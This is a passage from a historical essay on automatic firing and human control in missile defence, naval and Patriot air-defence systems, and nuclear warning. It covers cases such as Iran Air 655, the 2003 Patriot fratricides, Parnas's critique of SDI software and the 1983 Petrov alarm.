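The decision would also have differed from Safeguard's. Safeguard was designed to fire at objects predicted to land in the United States. A missile still in boost has not finished steering, so the defence would have had to fire before the missile's destination was certain. What looked like the start of an attack might be a test or a space launch, and shooting it down over Soviet territory could have started the war that the system was meant to prevent. A President could hardly release such weapons half an hour in advance, because there would be nothing to respond to. He could release them during a crisis, before any launch, but that would leave the computers to determine whether an attack had begun.

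The Senate Foreign Relations Committee discussed automatic firing in April 1984. As the story is usually told, officials explained that a boost-phase defence might have to respond so quickly that a computer would need to make the decision. Senator Paul Tsongas asked whether anyone had told the President that he was out of the decision, and George Keyworth, the President's science adviser, replied that he himself certainly had not. Later retellings tend to repeat only the sharpest lines, which makes it hard to tell whether Keyworth was conceding the point or dismissing it. Nobody had yet designed the system they were arguing about. The exchange is fair evidence that senior officials considered automatic firing possible, but it does little to show that the government had chosen it.

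### Parnas and the Eastport Group

Even if politicians had been willing to let computers fire, it was doubtful that the software could be trusted. In 1985 the Pentagon office in charge of SDI set up a panel on the computing it would need for battle management. One member, the software engineer David Parnas, resigned within weeks and explained why in a series of short papers. He had worked on military software for years and said he did not object to defence work in general.

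Parnas argued that the programmers could not know in advance what weapons and decoys the enemy would use, and that the enemy would try to defeat whatever they assumed. The programmers could never test the system under realistic conditions before a war. Other large military programs became dependable, as NTDS eventually did, because people found and corrected mistakes while using them, but this battle would be over before anyone could correct the software.

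Parnas also held that software differs from the products of older engineering fields. If a bridge carries 10 tonnes and then 20, an engineer can be confident that it will carry 15. A program that works with 10 targets and with 20 may still fail with 15, because a different combination of conditions makes it run different instructions. A program with 30 independent yes-or-no conditions has over a billion combinations (2³⁰), and testing one a second would take 34 years. Good engineers reduce the number they need to test by keeping parts of a program from affecting one another, but Parnas thought nobody knew how to do this well enough for SDI.

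He accepted that the software might happen to work, but argued that nobody could have good grounds for relying on it beforehand. He concluded that the United States could not safely give up its nuclear deterrent, while the Soviet Union would have to build more missiles in case the defence did work.

The remaining panel members, who became known as the Eastport Study Group, reported at the end of 1985. They agreed that the designs then under study relied too much on central control and treated software as something to add later. But they thought engineers could build reliable software if they chose the right structure from the start. They proposed many small battle groups of sensors and weapons that could each fight with little help from the others. Engineers could then test one group thoroughly and infer how the whole would behave.

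Groups that do not coordinate closely waste shots. Suppose two groups face 100 missiles and each can attack 50. If they divide the targets, they attack all 100, but if each picks 50 at random, they attack only 75 on average because they pick some of the same missiles. The Eastport members accepted some of this waste in return for simpler programs.

Safeguard's record gave some support to both sides. Its engineers had reached a conclusion similar to Eastport's, and their history recommended that designers of such systems decentralise control, break the work into small independent tasks and confine errors to where they occurred. They also credited strict reviews with shortening development by at least a quarter. Their software passed its acceptance tests, but those tests used simulated attacks, and the battle-planning software was never used against a real one, which was Parnas's complaint.

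The dispute depended on whether the battle groups would fail independently. If each of ten groups has a one in ten chance of failing and the failures are unrelated, the chance that all ten fail is one in ten billion. If the failures would instead come from a mistake about Soviet decoys in a program that all ten run, the groups would fail together, and the chance is still one in ten. Eastport's structure protects well against broken equipment and local errors, but it does little against a mistaken assumption that every group shares, and an intelligent enemy would look for one. Parnas had the better argument on whether anyone could rely on the system before its first battle.

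Requiring human approval would have dealt with only part of his objection. An officer could refuse to approve an attack if the computer misidentified a space launch as the start of a war, but if it lost track of half the missiles in a real attack, he could do nothing about it and probably would not know.

Congress wanted an independent opinion on SDI, so for the 1986 budget year it instructed the Office of Technology Assessment, its own advisory agency, to study whether the system was feasible and whether engineers could meet its software requirements. The resulting 1988 report is usually cited for its judgement that such a system had a significant chance of failing catastrophically the first time it was used in a war.

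### The 1987 law

By then Congress had also responded to Tsongas's question. Section 224 of Public Law 100-180, the defence authorisation act of 4 December 1987, dealt with strategic defences against missiles in the boost phase and the post-boost phase, when a missile's engines have burned out and it is releasing its warheads one after another. As usually quoted, the section forbade federal agencies to plan, fund or otherwise support command and control systems that would let such defences begin damaging or lethal fire "except by affirmative human decision at an appropriate level of authority".

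Congress required an "affirmative" decision, which ruled out a system that would open fire unless a person vetoed it. It didn't clearly require approval of each shot, because the restriction applied to beginning to fire, and a single order could cover hundreds of engagements. An officer who switched on an automatic mode after satellites had reported a mass launch would arguably have made an affirmative decision, even if computers then chose every target.

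It is less clear whether he could switch it on a week earlier, during a crisis. He would have acted affirmatively, but the computer would determine whether an attack had begun, the prospect that had alarmed the senators. A court or a Pentagon lawyer could read the section either way.

Congress also left the "appropriate level of authority" undefined. It did not name the President, so the section might permit him to delegate the decision to a general or to the officer on watch. Congress set no minimum time for the decision and did not require that the person see anything besides the computer's report, so an officer who pressed a button two seconds after a light came on would apparently have complied.

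The law covered only boost and post-boost defences, so it did not apply to weapons such as Spartan and Sprint, which attacked warheads later in flight. Safeguard might have complied anyway, since its missiles could not fire until people had released them. Congress was most concerned about the phase in which people would have the least time and the least certainty about an attack. The law left designers free to automate defences in the last seconds before impact, where the military case for automation was strongest.

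The law probably still applies. Its main provision covers a kind of defence, not only the SDI programme, which ended under that name in 1993, and it has no expiry date. The notes to the U.S. Code's *Weapon systems for which procurement funding requested in budget* include a December 2017 law that directed the Missile Defense Agency to develop interceptors in space capable of boost-phase defence. That law gives details about contracts and a possible test in 2022 but does not address who or what may order the interceptors to fire. American courts are reluctant to treat a later law's silence as repealing an earlier law. Unless Congress has repealed section 224 elsewhere, the designers of any such interceptor must therefore still allow time for a human decision, in addition to the time needed by the satellites, the computers and the interceptor's flight.

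## Automatic firing modes on ships and missile batteries, 1970s to 2003

When Congress required a human decision for boost-phase defences in 1987, American warships and missile batteries already had weapons that could fire without one. Navies had wanted such weapons since the late 1960s to defend against anti-ship missiles. In October 1967 Egyptian boats sank the Israeli destroyer *Eilat* with Soviet-made missiles. In the 1970s manufacturers began selling sea-skimmers, such as the French Exocet, which flew only a few metres above the waves, so a ship's radar could not detect them until they were close.

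### The radar horizon

Because of the curve of the earth, the range in kilometres at which a radar can first detect a missile is about

4.12 × (√*r* + √*m*)

where *r* is the height of the radar and *m* the height of the missile, both in metres. (The 4.12 comes from the size of the earth, with an allowance for the slight bending of radar waves in air.) For a radar at 20 metres and a missile at 5 metres, the range is 4.12 × (4.47 + 2.24), or about 28 kilometres. A missile flying at 300 metres a second covers that distance in 92 seconds, and one flying at 700 metres a second takes 39.

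The crew can't use all of this time. Suppose the radar and computer need 10 seconds to form a steady track, and the ship's missile must intercept the attacker at least 3 kilometres away and takes 5 seconds to get there.

| | Attacker at 300 metres a second | Attacker at 700 metres a second |
|---|---|---|
| From the horizon to the ship | 92 s | 39 s |
| Last 3 kilometres, too close to intercept | −10 s | −4 s |
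| Flight of the ship's missile | −5 s | −5 s |
| Forming a track | −10 s | −10 s |
| Left for people | 67 s | 20 s |

Mounting the radar ten metres higher would add only 14 seconds against the slower missile and 6 against the faster one. The figures also depend on the radar detecting the missile as soon as it crosses the horizon, but radar reflections from waves may hide a small missile until much later. If the radar first detects it at 15 kilometres, people have 25 seconds to deal with the slower missile and 2 with the faster one. An alert officer could therefore approve each shot against a single slow missile, but probably not against a fast one or several at once.

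### Automatic modes at sea

The Royal Navy's Sea Wolf, a short-range missile system, entered service in 1979. By the usual account, its computer used the speed and course of approaching objects to identify the most dangerous one, pointed a tracking radar at it and could launch a missile without further orders. The computer then steered the missile towards the target by radio.

The U.S. Navy's Phalanx, which followed in 1980, is a rapid-firing gun with its own radars and computer. It tracks both its shells and the target, and corrects its aim until they meet. Its effective range is only about 1.5 kilometres, which a missile flying at 300 metres a second covers in 5 seconds, so the crew must switch on the automatic mode before an attack. Phalanx does not check whether an approaching object is friendly.

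Aegis, which entered service on the cruiser USS *Ticonderoga* in 1983, combines a long-range radar with computers that direct a ship's larger missiles. Officers give it rules, which the Navy calls doctrine, and the computer applies them to every track. The Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988) lists some of the rules in use on the cruiser USS *Vincennes* when it shot down an airliner. Under one, the computer labeled unidentified aircraft as "assumed enemy" if they flew above 55,000 feet at 1,150 to 2,200 knots. Others alerted the crew to aircraft approaching within certain ranges. Aegis is usually described as also allowing rules that let the computer fire at any track that meets them. The designers of its predecessor, NTDS, had deliberately avoided this.

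Unlike these three systems, CAPTOR, an American mine that also entered service in 1979, had no crew to watch it and intervene. An aircraft, ship or submarine laid the mine, a capsule holding a torpedo, in deep water. The mine used sound to detect submarines, filtered out surface ships, and released the torpedo when it calculated that a submarine was close enough. The people who laid it chose the place and the settings, perhaps weeks earlier, but nobody was there to select or approve the target.

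The table summarises the automatic modes of these weapons and of Patriot, the Army's missile system. Some details come from general descriptions because armed forces keep the exact firing rules secret.

| System | In service | What triggers firing | Limits people set beforehand | How people stop it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sea Wolf | 1979 | A track whose speed and course threaten the ship | Threat criteria and firing sectors | Leave automatic mode, or stop steering the missile |
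| CAPTOR | 1979 | The sound of a submarine within reach | Location, sound settings, active period | They can't, once they have laid it |
| Phalanx | 1980 | A fast object on course to hit the ship or pass close by | Range of speeds and firing sectors | "Hold fire" control |
| Aegis | 1983 | A track that meets a stored rule | Range, height, speed and identity in each rule | Firing key before launch, an order to the missile after it |
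| Patriot | 1984 | A track that the computer classifies as a threat | Classification criteria and choice of mode | Halt the engagement, put launchers on standby, or abort in flight |

### Modes that crews had and modes they used

A weapon may have an automatic mode that its crew never used in combat. In the Falklands War of 1982, HMS *Brilliant* shot down two Argentine aircraft with Sea Wolf, but the system failed when a second group arrived shortly afterwards. Two weeks later, the Sea Wolf on HMS *Broadsword* lost its target when another British ship crossed its line of fire. Neither engagement proves that the crew used the automatic mode.

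Phalanx has a clearer record of not firing. In May 1987 an Iraqi aircraft hit the frigate USS *Stark* with two Exocets, killing 37 sailors. By the usual account, the crew had left Phalanx on standby. On *Vincennes* a year later, one of the two Phalanx guns was broken and the other was in automatic mode with "hold fire" switched on, so it could track a target but not shoot. In the 1991 Gulf War a Phalanx on USS *Jarrett* reportedly fired automatically at a cloud of metal strips that the battleship *Missouri* had released to confuse an enemy missile. Some of its rounds hit *Missouri*. The first widely reported case of a Phalanx destroying a missile aimed at a warship came in January 2024, in the Red Sea.

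Nobody used CAPTOR in combat before the Navy retired it around 2001, and there seems to be no well-documented case from this period of an Aegis ship firing missiles automatically in battle. Patriot is therefore the best test of an automatic mode in war.

### How Patriot's automatic mode came into use

In *Patriot Wars*, Hawley (2017) draws on more than 35 years as an air defence officer and then an Army psychologist to describe the Patriot missile system. Patriot needs an operator's approval to fire in its semi-automatic mode, but in its automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it. Hawley once asked an engineer at the contractor where the automatic mode's rules came from, and learned that the company had adapted them from Safeguard.

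Safeguard was meant to fight at the edge of space in a nuclear war, when the risk of a mistaken launch would have seemed small compared with the risk of not firing. Patriot had to operate at lower altitudes, among friendly aircraft. Early studies in which Hawley took part found its rules too "brittle" to handle unusual or ambiguous cases reliably. When the Army fielded Patriot in January 1984, it told crews not to use the automatic mode.

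Patriot crews switched to automatic mode in the 1991 war because an operator could not manage the details of intercepting an Iraqi Scud ballistic missile in the time available. Hawley describes the first Scud engagement as the start of "a brave new era of lethal autonomy". Scientists later disputed how many Scuds Patriot had destroyed, and there were anecdotal reports of near misses with friendly aircraft. But the Army was pleased with the system after the war and, in Hawley's view, began to trust the automatic mode more than it deserved.

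### Iran Air Flight 655

On 3 July 1988, while fighting Iranian gunboats, *Vincennes* fired two missiles at an Iranian airliner over the Persian Gulf and killed all 290 people aboard. Rules of engagement revised after the attack on *Stark* emphasised that commanders in the Gulf did not have to wait for an enemy to shoot first. Investigators compared the ship's data tapes with the crew's testimony.

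| Time (GMT) | Recorded by the ship's computers | Done or reported by the crew |
|---|---|---|
| 06:47 | Aircraft 47 miles away at 900 feet, sending a civilian code | An operator labels it "unknown assumed enemy" |
| 06:50 | 34 miles, 6,160 feet, civilian code only | An operator reports a military code, and others hear "F-14", a fighter |
| 06:51 | 29 miles, 7,000 feet | The ship reports that it will fire at 20 miles unless the aircraft turns away |
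| 06:52 | 20 miles, about 10,000 feet | The captain holds fire, and some operators report a descent |
| 06:53 | 16 miles, 11,230 feet | The aircraft climbs, but reports of a descent continue |
| 06:54:05 | Above 12,000 feet | The captain turns the firing key |
| 06:54:43 | 8 miles, 13,500 feet | The missiles hit |

The crew made the two most important mistakes, about the airliner's identity and altitude, even though the main computer's data was correct. The airliner sent only a civilian code, but the identification operator saw a military code on a separate device, which he had to adjust by hand as the aircraft moved. He had apparently left it pointed at the airport, which the Iranian air force also used, and it may have picked up a military aircraft there. He also checked the airline timetable, but the flight had left 27 minutes late. An officer called out that the aircraft might be commercial,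 and the captain, William Rogers, raised his hand to acknowledge him.

One petty officer kept announcing over the internal circuit that the aircraft was descending and speeding up. The numbers on his console would have shown it climbing. The captain's main adviser on air defence could see the same numbers but passed on the report without checking them. One man who accepted the report explained that "data to me doesn't mean anything, because I reacted to people" he knew to be reliable. Medical experts told the inquiry that the petty officer might have experienced "scenario fulfillment", in which a person who is certain of what is happening rejects information that does not fit.

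The engagement required human approval throughout. An operator pressed a button more than 20 times to request the radar beam that would guide the missiles, but the system did not provide it because an officer had not completed the authorisation. That officer was pressing "engage" before selecting a weapon. The captain had four minutes' warning of the aircraft but, according to General George Crist, head of the regional command, less than a minute to make the final decision.

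The design of the system still contributed. The captain's large screens could not show altitude, so the crew had to read it from a small display. The numbering of tracks may also have caused confusion, as false tracks had in the early trials of NTDS. *Vincennes* first gave the airliner the number 4474. When the frigate USS *Sides* reported it as 4131, the computers correctly matched the two tracks and kept the second number. Three minutes later a British ship used 4474 for a friendly military aircraft more than 100 miles away, and an operator on *Vincennes* selected that track for five seconds. Later analysts have suggested that somebody read out the altitude of the wrong aircraft. The inquiry did not establish this, but it would explain a report that investigators attributed to stress. *Machine Failing* (2024) argues that flaws in how the military buys systems and develops software contributed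 to this accident and to Patriot's in 2003.

Senior officers disagreed about how much the false altitude mattered. Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, thought it was unlikely to have been decisive, because the aircraft was close, came from a military airfield and did not answer warnings. Crist thought the last report of a descent "may have been pivotal". The captain of *Sides* saw the aircraft climb and judged it no threat, but it was not flying towards his ship and he was not fighting gunboats.

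Crowe repeated the error publicly, announcing at first that the plane had been diving at more than 500 miles an hour. The Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate* reported that the inquiry found it had been climbing at no more than 475.

Whether the computer would have decided better than the crew depends on its rules. A rule to fire only at descending aircraft would have spared the airliner, while a rule to fire at every "assumed enemy" approaching within ten miles would have destroyed it. The local command's orders were to give that label to all aircraft coming from Iran, and Crist had those orders corrected afterwards.

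### The Tornado and the F/A-18

In the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot crews trusted their computers when the computers were wrong. The crews' main task was to stop ballistic missiles, but they were also allowed to defend themselves against anti-radiation missiles, which home in on radars. Early on 23 March, a battery in Kuwait destroyed a British Tornado jet returning to base, killing both crew members. Eleven days later, Patriot missiles killed the pilot of a U.S. Navy F/A-18 over Iraq.

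| | Tornado | F/A-18 |
|---|---|---|
| Computer's classification | Anti-radiation missile | Ballistic missile |
| What was there | A friendly aircraft descending to land | A false track, with a friendly aircraft near it |
| Mode | Disputed | Automatic, with launchers first on standby |
| Human action | Crew launched in self-defence | Director ordered launchers to "ready" |

The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) explains how the first mistake came about. Patriot's makers had given it broad criteria so that it could recognise many kinds of anti-radiation missile from around the world, and the Tornado met them as it began its descent. The aircraft did not answer the battery's coded challenge, probably because its identification equipment had lost power without warning the crew. Nor could it answer a simpler challenge, because the battery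 had not loaded the codes for it. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the battery's crew could reach their headquarters only by radio relay through another battery. The British board called this "autonomous" operation, meaning that the battery was cut off, not that it fired by itself.

The crew had about a minute to decide. If they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its path changed. The British account says that the crew launched the missile, which suggests that somebody approved it, but does not name the firing mode. The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, found that Patriot's operating procedure in the war was "largely automatic". Hawley's account also implies that batteries were running in automatic mode. The crew may therefore have pressed a button to fire or only failed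 to stop the system, but in either case they accepted the computer's classification.

After this accident, commanders wanted a second check before any launch. They had crews put their launchers on standby but left the system in automatic mode, so that it could prepare an engagement without completing it. Then radar interference produced a false ballistic missile track. The tactical director, an officer at battalion headquarters, ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." According to Hawley, he meant only to prepare. He either did not know or forgot that the batteries were in automatic mode and that the first launcher to become ready would fire. On its final approach, the Patriot missile used its own homing radar to search for the nonexistent ballistic missile and detected the F/A-18 instead.

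Because of the standby order, an ordinary readiness command acted as a firing command. In the terms used for earlier systems, the director enabled automatic fire without realising it.

### Automation bias

*Not by widgets alone* (Hawley, Armed Forces Journal, 2011) describes an Army research team's findings on the two accidents. The team blamed automation bias, the crews' over-reliance on the computer, but traced this to decisions that designers, trainers and commanders had made years before. Designers had automated every function they could and left the operators to monitor the result and override mistakes. The Army had taught crews to react quickly and trust the system. Its own board of inquiry later criticised the training for its "rote drills".

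Training mattered because even a computer that rarely made mistakes could produce a large share of false alarms. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in the war, and Patriot engaged nine ballistic missiles. If the computer had mistaken one sortie in 10,000 for a missile, it would have produced about four false alarms, nearly a third of the total. In fact, two of the 11 engagements by American Patriot units hit friendly aircraft. The British board found that crews had practised mainly on real attacks, and such crews would have expected almost every alarm to be genuine.

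Long quiet watches made the job harder. General Michael Vane, who asked for the Army study, called the problem "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". An operator who has done little for hours knows less about what is in the air and takes longer to work out whether the computer is wrong. Hawley concludes that an automated system with a poorly trained crew is in effect fully automatic, even if the crew have a veto. He adds that officials were satisfied that a person was in control if there was "a warm body at the system's control station".

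The Tornado is the clearest case of automation bias. The F/A-18 fits less well, because commanders had already begun to distrust the computer and had tried to slow it down. The false track deceived them, but the immediate cause was a misunderstanding about what the mode would do. On *Vincennes* in 1988, the crew made the opposite error and believed one another over correct data from the machine. Telling crews to trust their computers less might have saved the Tornado, but it could have made an accident like the one on *Vincennes* more likely. In each case, people needed time to check the claim against other evidence, and the habit of doing so.

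Hawley had warned the Army about these dangers in an unpublished paper in 1992. He says a member of the investigating team told him the paper had "predicted everything". He has an interest in showing that he was right, but the Defense Science Board independently reached a similar view of the training and the automatic procedures. It also blamed equipment problems that had nothing to do with the crews' trust. The coded challenge system had performed "very poorly", as it had in many exercises, and batteries, aircraft and ships did not share a common picture of the sky. If the Tornado's reply had worked, the computer would not have classified the aircraft as a missile.

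### Remedies and their results

After the *Vincennes* inquiry, Defense Secretary Frank Carlucci announced changes to the displays on Aegis cruisers and psychological testing of their operators, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors*. Crowe wanted the large screens to show whether an aircraft was climbing or descending. The Navy later paid for a research programme on decisions under stress, which tested new displays and team training. The effect of these measures is hard to judge because such accidents are rare. In December 2024 another Aegis cruiser, USS *Gettysburg*, shot down an American F/A-18 in the Red Sea and narrowly missed a second, according to Defense-Aerospace's *How USS Gettysburg Misidentified Friendly F/A-18 Super Hornets and Opened Fire* (2025). The earlier changes may have helped, but they evidently did not remove the danger.

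Nobody on *Vincennes* was punished. A memorandum in the Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988) withdrew the one censure that a commander had issued. American investigators found no negligence in the Tornado case, according to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). In the F/A-18 case, an Army board recommended reprimanding the tactical director for not aborting the missile in flight. Hawley thought this was unfair because the crews had done what the Army had trained them to do and the mistake was much easier to see afterwards.

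The quickest remedy came after the second accident in 2003, when the Air Force, which controlled Patriot's operations, withdrew the batteries' permission to fire even in self-defence. Crews now needed specific authorisation from an Air Force controller. There were no more accidental launches, but no more enemy missiles arrived either. Hawley argues that a controller often could not have answered in time to stop a ballistic missile, so the rule in effect took Patriot out of the war. The restriction was still in place in 2017.

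The Army later added a feature called Weapon Safe, which again required crews to approve each Patriot engagement, so an order to bring launchers from standby to ready could no longer fire a missile. This would probably have prevented the launch at the F/A-18, which followed such an order. It might not have saved the Tornado, because the Patriot crew believed they were under attack and had reason to approve the launch.

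To prepare operators for such cases, the Army began teaching them to question the computer's classification and added incidents like those of 2003 to their training. Hawley's team also ran a trial course in which experts coached crews from a working unit through difficult cases. The results were good, and the Army let units acquire the training equipment, but it largely ignored the teaching method, which the team considered more important. It also did not lengthen the courses much and kept moving people to new jobs before they became expert. In later tests of Patriot's software, crews still made mistakes like those of 2003, particularly when events departed from the script.

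## Nuclear warning and retaliation since 1960

Patriot crews had learned to expect genuine alarms, but every warning of a nuclear attack so far has been false. The officers who watch for nuclear missiles usually have no weapon that could stop an attack. They advise a national leader, who may order retaliation before the first warhead lands.

### From the sensor to the launch crew

Two senators investigating false alarms for the Senate Armed Services Committee described the first steps of American missile warning in *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (Hart and Goldwater, 1980). Satellites detected the heat of a rocket's engines shortly after launch, and computers compared it with earlier recordings of Soviet missiles. Ground radars detected the missile itself some minutes later. Because the satellites and radars relied on different physical effects, a natural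 event that caused a false reading in one would probably not do so in the other.

NORAD's command post in Colorado analysed the data and sent its results to the Pentagon's command centre, a backup in Maryland, and the Strategic Air Command, which controlled the bombers and land-based missiles. The satellites and one type of radar also sent data directly to all four posts.

If the data were ambiguous, duty officers at the four posts discussed them in a "missile display conference". If the NORAD commander thought a threat was possible, a "threat assessment conference" brought in more senior people, such as the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. Only the third level, the "missile attack conference", included the President. In 1979 and the first half of 1980, the officers held 3,703 routine display conferences and another 147, nearly two a week, about detections of possible threats to North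 America. Between January 1979 and the senators' report in October 1980, they held four threat assessment conferences, but nobody had ever called a missile attack conference.

By the usual account, a President who decides to retaliate identifies himself with a code, and the Pentagon sends the forces a short coded order. Missile crews compare the order with codes kept in a safe, then turn their keys.

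| Link | Computers and machines | People |
|---|---|---|
| Detect | Sensors measure heat and movement, computers compare them with known missiles | Staff run the sensors |
| Assess | Calculate numbers, courses and impact points | Duty officers and the NORAD commander judge whether the attack is real |
| Decide | Display the warning | The President chooses whether and how to retaliate |
| Order | Transmit the message | Officers prepare it and confirm who gave it |
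| Launch | Run the countdown and guide the missile | Crews check the order and turn the keys |

Computers therefore determined most of what anyone knew about an attack, but no weapon would fire unless the President and his officers acted. This was decision support in the terms used here. In *Russia's Doomsday Weapons* (Blair, 1993), however, the nuclear-command expert Bruce Blair wrote that from the 1950s until at least the mid-1980s American commanders had advance authority to retaliate if they lost contact with national leaders and saw signs of nuclear explosions on American soil. He also wrote that the armed forces of both countries held all the codes needed for an all-out attack, so the need for a presidential order was a matter of law and discipline. Both arrangements gave people other than the President, rather than computers, the authority or the means to launch.

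### A choice from a list

A President with only a few minutes to respond cannot plan a nuclear war, so military staff plan it months ahead. They match warheads to targets with the help of computers, check that the explosions will not destroy other American warheads, and group the attacks into numbered options. By the usual account, the first combined American plan, which took effect in 1961, left the President little choice but to attack the Soviet Union, China and their allies together. Later plans added options for smaller attacks.

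Picking one of 64 prepared options is equivalent to answering six yes-or-no questions (2⁶ = 64). Deciding separately whether to fire each of 1,000 missiles would take 1,000 answers, and choosing targets would take more. Prepared options save time and make the order short enough to send quickly, but they also mean that planners have already decided which cities and bases to group together. The President can still refuse every option, which is his most important choice. He resembles the officer at an NTDS console, who could reject a recommendation but had not set the values behind it.

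Soviet leaders also rehearsed such a choice. The National Security Archive's *Previously Classified Interviews with Former Soviet Officials Reveal U.S. Strategic Intelligence Failure* (2009) describes a 1972 exercise in which officers told Leonid Brezhnev that an American attack would kill 80 million Soviet citizens, then asked him to push a button. A general who was there recalled that Brezhnev "trembled" and asked his defence minister whether this was definitely an exercise. This is one man's memory from long afterwards, but it suggests that a leader may hesitate even when his subordinates have left him only a button to push.

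### Five false alarms

| Alarm | Cause | Duration | How people detected the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 October 1960, United States | Radar echoes from the rising moon | Probably minutes, but retellings are vague | The Soviet leader was in New York, and nothing else suggested war |
| 9 November 1979, United States | Simulated attack data in the live computer system | About six minutes, by the usual account | The sensors themselves showed no attack |
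| 3 June 1980, United States | Failed circuit in a communications device | Staff rejected the data within minutes | No sensor reports, random numbers, and different displays at different posts |
| 6 June 1980, United States | The same circuit, while engineers were trying to reproduce the fault | Staff rejected the data within minutes | No sensor reports |
| 26 September 1983, Soviet Union | Sunlight reflected from high clouds into a satellite's sensors | Perhaps a quarter of an hour, until radars could have confirmed an attack | The duty officer doubted it, and no confirmation came |

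The 1960 alarm came from a new radar at Thule in Greenland. A radar measures distance by timing an echo, and it can wrongly match a very late echo to a more recent pulse. If a radar sends a pulse every 40 milliseconds, a radio wave has time between pulses to travel to an object 6,000 kilometres away and back, so the program treats everything it detects as closer than that. An echo from the moon, 385,000 kilometres away, would arrive shortly after the 64th further pulse, and the moon would appear to be 1,000 kilometres from the radar.

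As the story is usually told, NORAD's deputy commander, the Canadian Air Marshal Roy Slemon, asked where Nikita Khrushchev was. The Soviet leader was at the United Nations in New York, which made a Soviet nuclear attack seem unlikely. Slemon used information that the computer did not have, which is the best argument for a human check. But if Khrushchev had been in Moscow, the answer would have made the alarm seem slightly more credible. The incident also provides little evidence of how a President would have reacted, since the officers settled the matter first.

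Hart and Goldwater reported only the cause of the November 1979 alarm: someone had accidentally introduced simulated data into NORAD's computers. By the usual account, fighters took off, as did the President's emergency command aircraft, without him aboard. Officers compared the display with reports from the sensors and found no missiles. This check worked because the false data had entered the system after the sensors. It would not have caught a sensor error, and forces had begun to react before it was complete.

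### The circuit failure of June 1980

At about 2:26 a.m. on 3 June 1980, a display at Strategic Air Command showed two submarine-launched missiles. Eighteen seconds later it showed more. The staff telephoned NORAD, which had no sign of any launch, but the duty controller still sent bomber crews to their aircraft to start the engines. The display cleared and then showed land-based missiles. Later, the Pentagon's display showed submarine-launched missiles.

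The fault was in a device that put NORAD's results into messages. To test the lines, NORAD continuously sent the other posts a message in the format of a real attack warning, with zeros where the number of missiles would go. A circuit in the device failed and randomly replaced some of the zeros with 2s. NORAD's staff had no display of what their own equipment was sending, so they saw nothing wrong.

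All the posts concluded within minutes that the data were false, but the confusion continued. The Pentagon's duty officer called a threat assessment conference, partly to make sure everyone knew there was no attack. The conference triggered its own protective routine, and the Pacific Command's airborne command post took off after NORAD's commander had confirmed there was no threat.

The senators concluded that the country had not been close to nuclear war. People had evaluated the data at every step, they wrote, and "we are not controlled by" computers. This was a fair conclusion about the launch of weapons, but it is less convincing about the bomber alert, because the duty officer had standing instructions to alert the crews on any indication of attack and followed them much as a program would have. The Air Force later told him that, under most conditions, he should first compare NORAD's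 data with the direct sensor reports.

The error was also easy to dismiss, because the circuit filled the displays with random 2s and showed each post a different, senseless attack. A fault that sent the same plausible raid to every post would have been harder to dismiss, although the direct sensor reports would still have contradicted it. The senators also raised the opposite danger, that the staff might have spent the available minutes looking for a fault if a real attack had followed some stray data.

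The incident exposed a weakness in relying on two kinds of sensor to guard against false alarms. Satellites and radars, like the Eastport Group's battle groups, protect against error only if they fail independently. If each independently gives a false alarm in one hour out of 1,000, both will do so in the same hour about once in 114 years. But in 1979 and 1980 the errors arose in equipment that handled the combined results, where a single fault could imitate an attack that both kinds of sensor had detected.

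### Petrov's judgement

In September 1983 the Soviet satellite warning system reported one American missile and then four more. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was the duty officer at its command centre south of Moscow. According to Klare's *'Skynet' Revisited* (2020), Petrov waited before informing his superiors and eventually told them he believed the warning was a computer error. By the usual account, he reasoned that the United States would not start a war with five missiles and that the satellite system was too new to trust.

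A programmer could have told the computer to treat a report of fewer than, say, 50 missiles as doubtful until radar confirmed it. Klare, an arms-control writer, therefore goes too far when he concludes that machines "are not capable of such doubts or hesitations". Petrov's advantage was that he could think of this rule during the alarm, even though nobody had written it into the system. But if the United States had fired a few missiles first to destroy Soviet command posts, his reasoning would have delayed the warning of a real attack.

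Petrov did not have the authority to launch anything. His superiors, the General Staff and the Soviet leader would all have had to act on his report, and some of them might have shared his doubts. His scepticism kept a false report from moving up the chain with his endorsement, but this does not prove that he prevented a war, and nobody can say how many other officers would have done the same. Five well-known alarms that ended safely are a poor basis for estimating how often people will be right about such alarms, since one failure might have left nobody to study the record.

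### Launch on warning

Launch on warning makes these errors much more dangerous, because a ballistic missile cannot be recalled. Its supporters argue that an enemy has no reason to attack missile silos if they will be empty when the warheads arrive. The policy also requires no new missiles. Critics reply that submarines would survive an attack and could retaliate later, so a President can wait for proof. A President's willingness to wait depends largely on trust in the surviving forces and the communications to them.

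Round numbers give an estimate of how long the President has to decide. Suppose a land-based missile takes 30 minutes to arrive and radar confirms the satellite report after 12. The staff need 3 more minutes to assess the attack and reach the President. Sending the order and launching take 5 minutes, and American missiles must be gone a minute before impact, so he has from minute 15 to minute 24, or nine minutes. A missile fired from a submarine offshore might take only 10 minutes to arrive. Even if the staff skip the radar check and reach the President at minute 4, he must decide immediately.

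Science for the People, a magazine of politically radical scientists, noted that even supporters did not think launch on warning could be absolutely reliable. Herbert York, a former director of the Livermore weapons laboratory, wrote against launch on warning in 1969 because he feared the consequences, though he considered it "technically viable". Even a small yearly risk adds up. If there were a 1 in 100 chance each year of a false alarm convincing enough to reach the President, and a 1 in 10 chance that he would fire in response, the chance of an accidental war over 40 years would be about 4 per cent. These figures are invented, and the real ones are unknown.

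The practice continued after the Cold War. According to an article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2012), the United States and Russia each had approximately 1,000 warheads on missiles ready to launch with about 15 minutes of warning. This readiness gives a President the option to launch on warning but does not make the launch automatic.

### Johnson v. Weinberger

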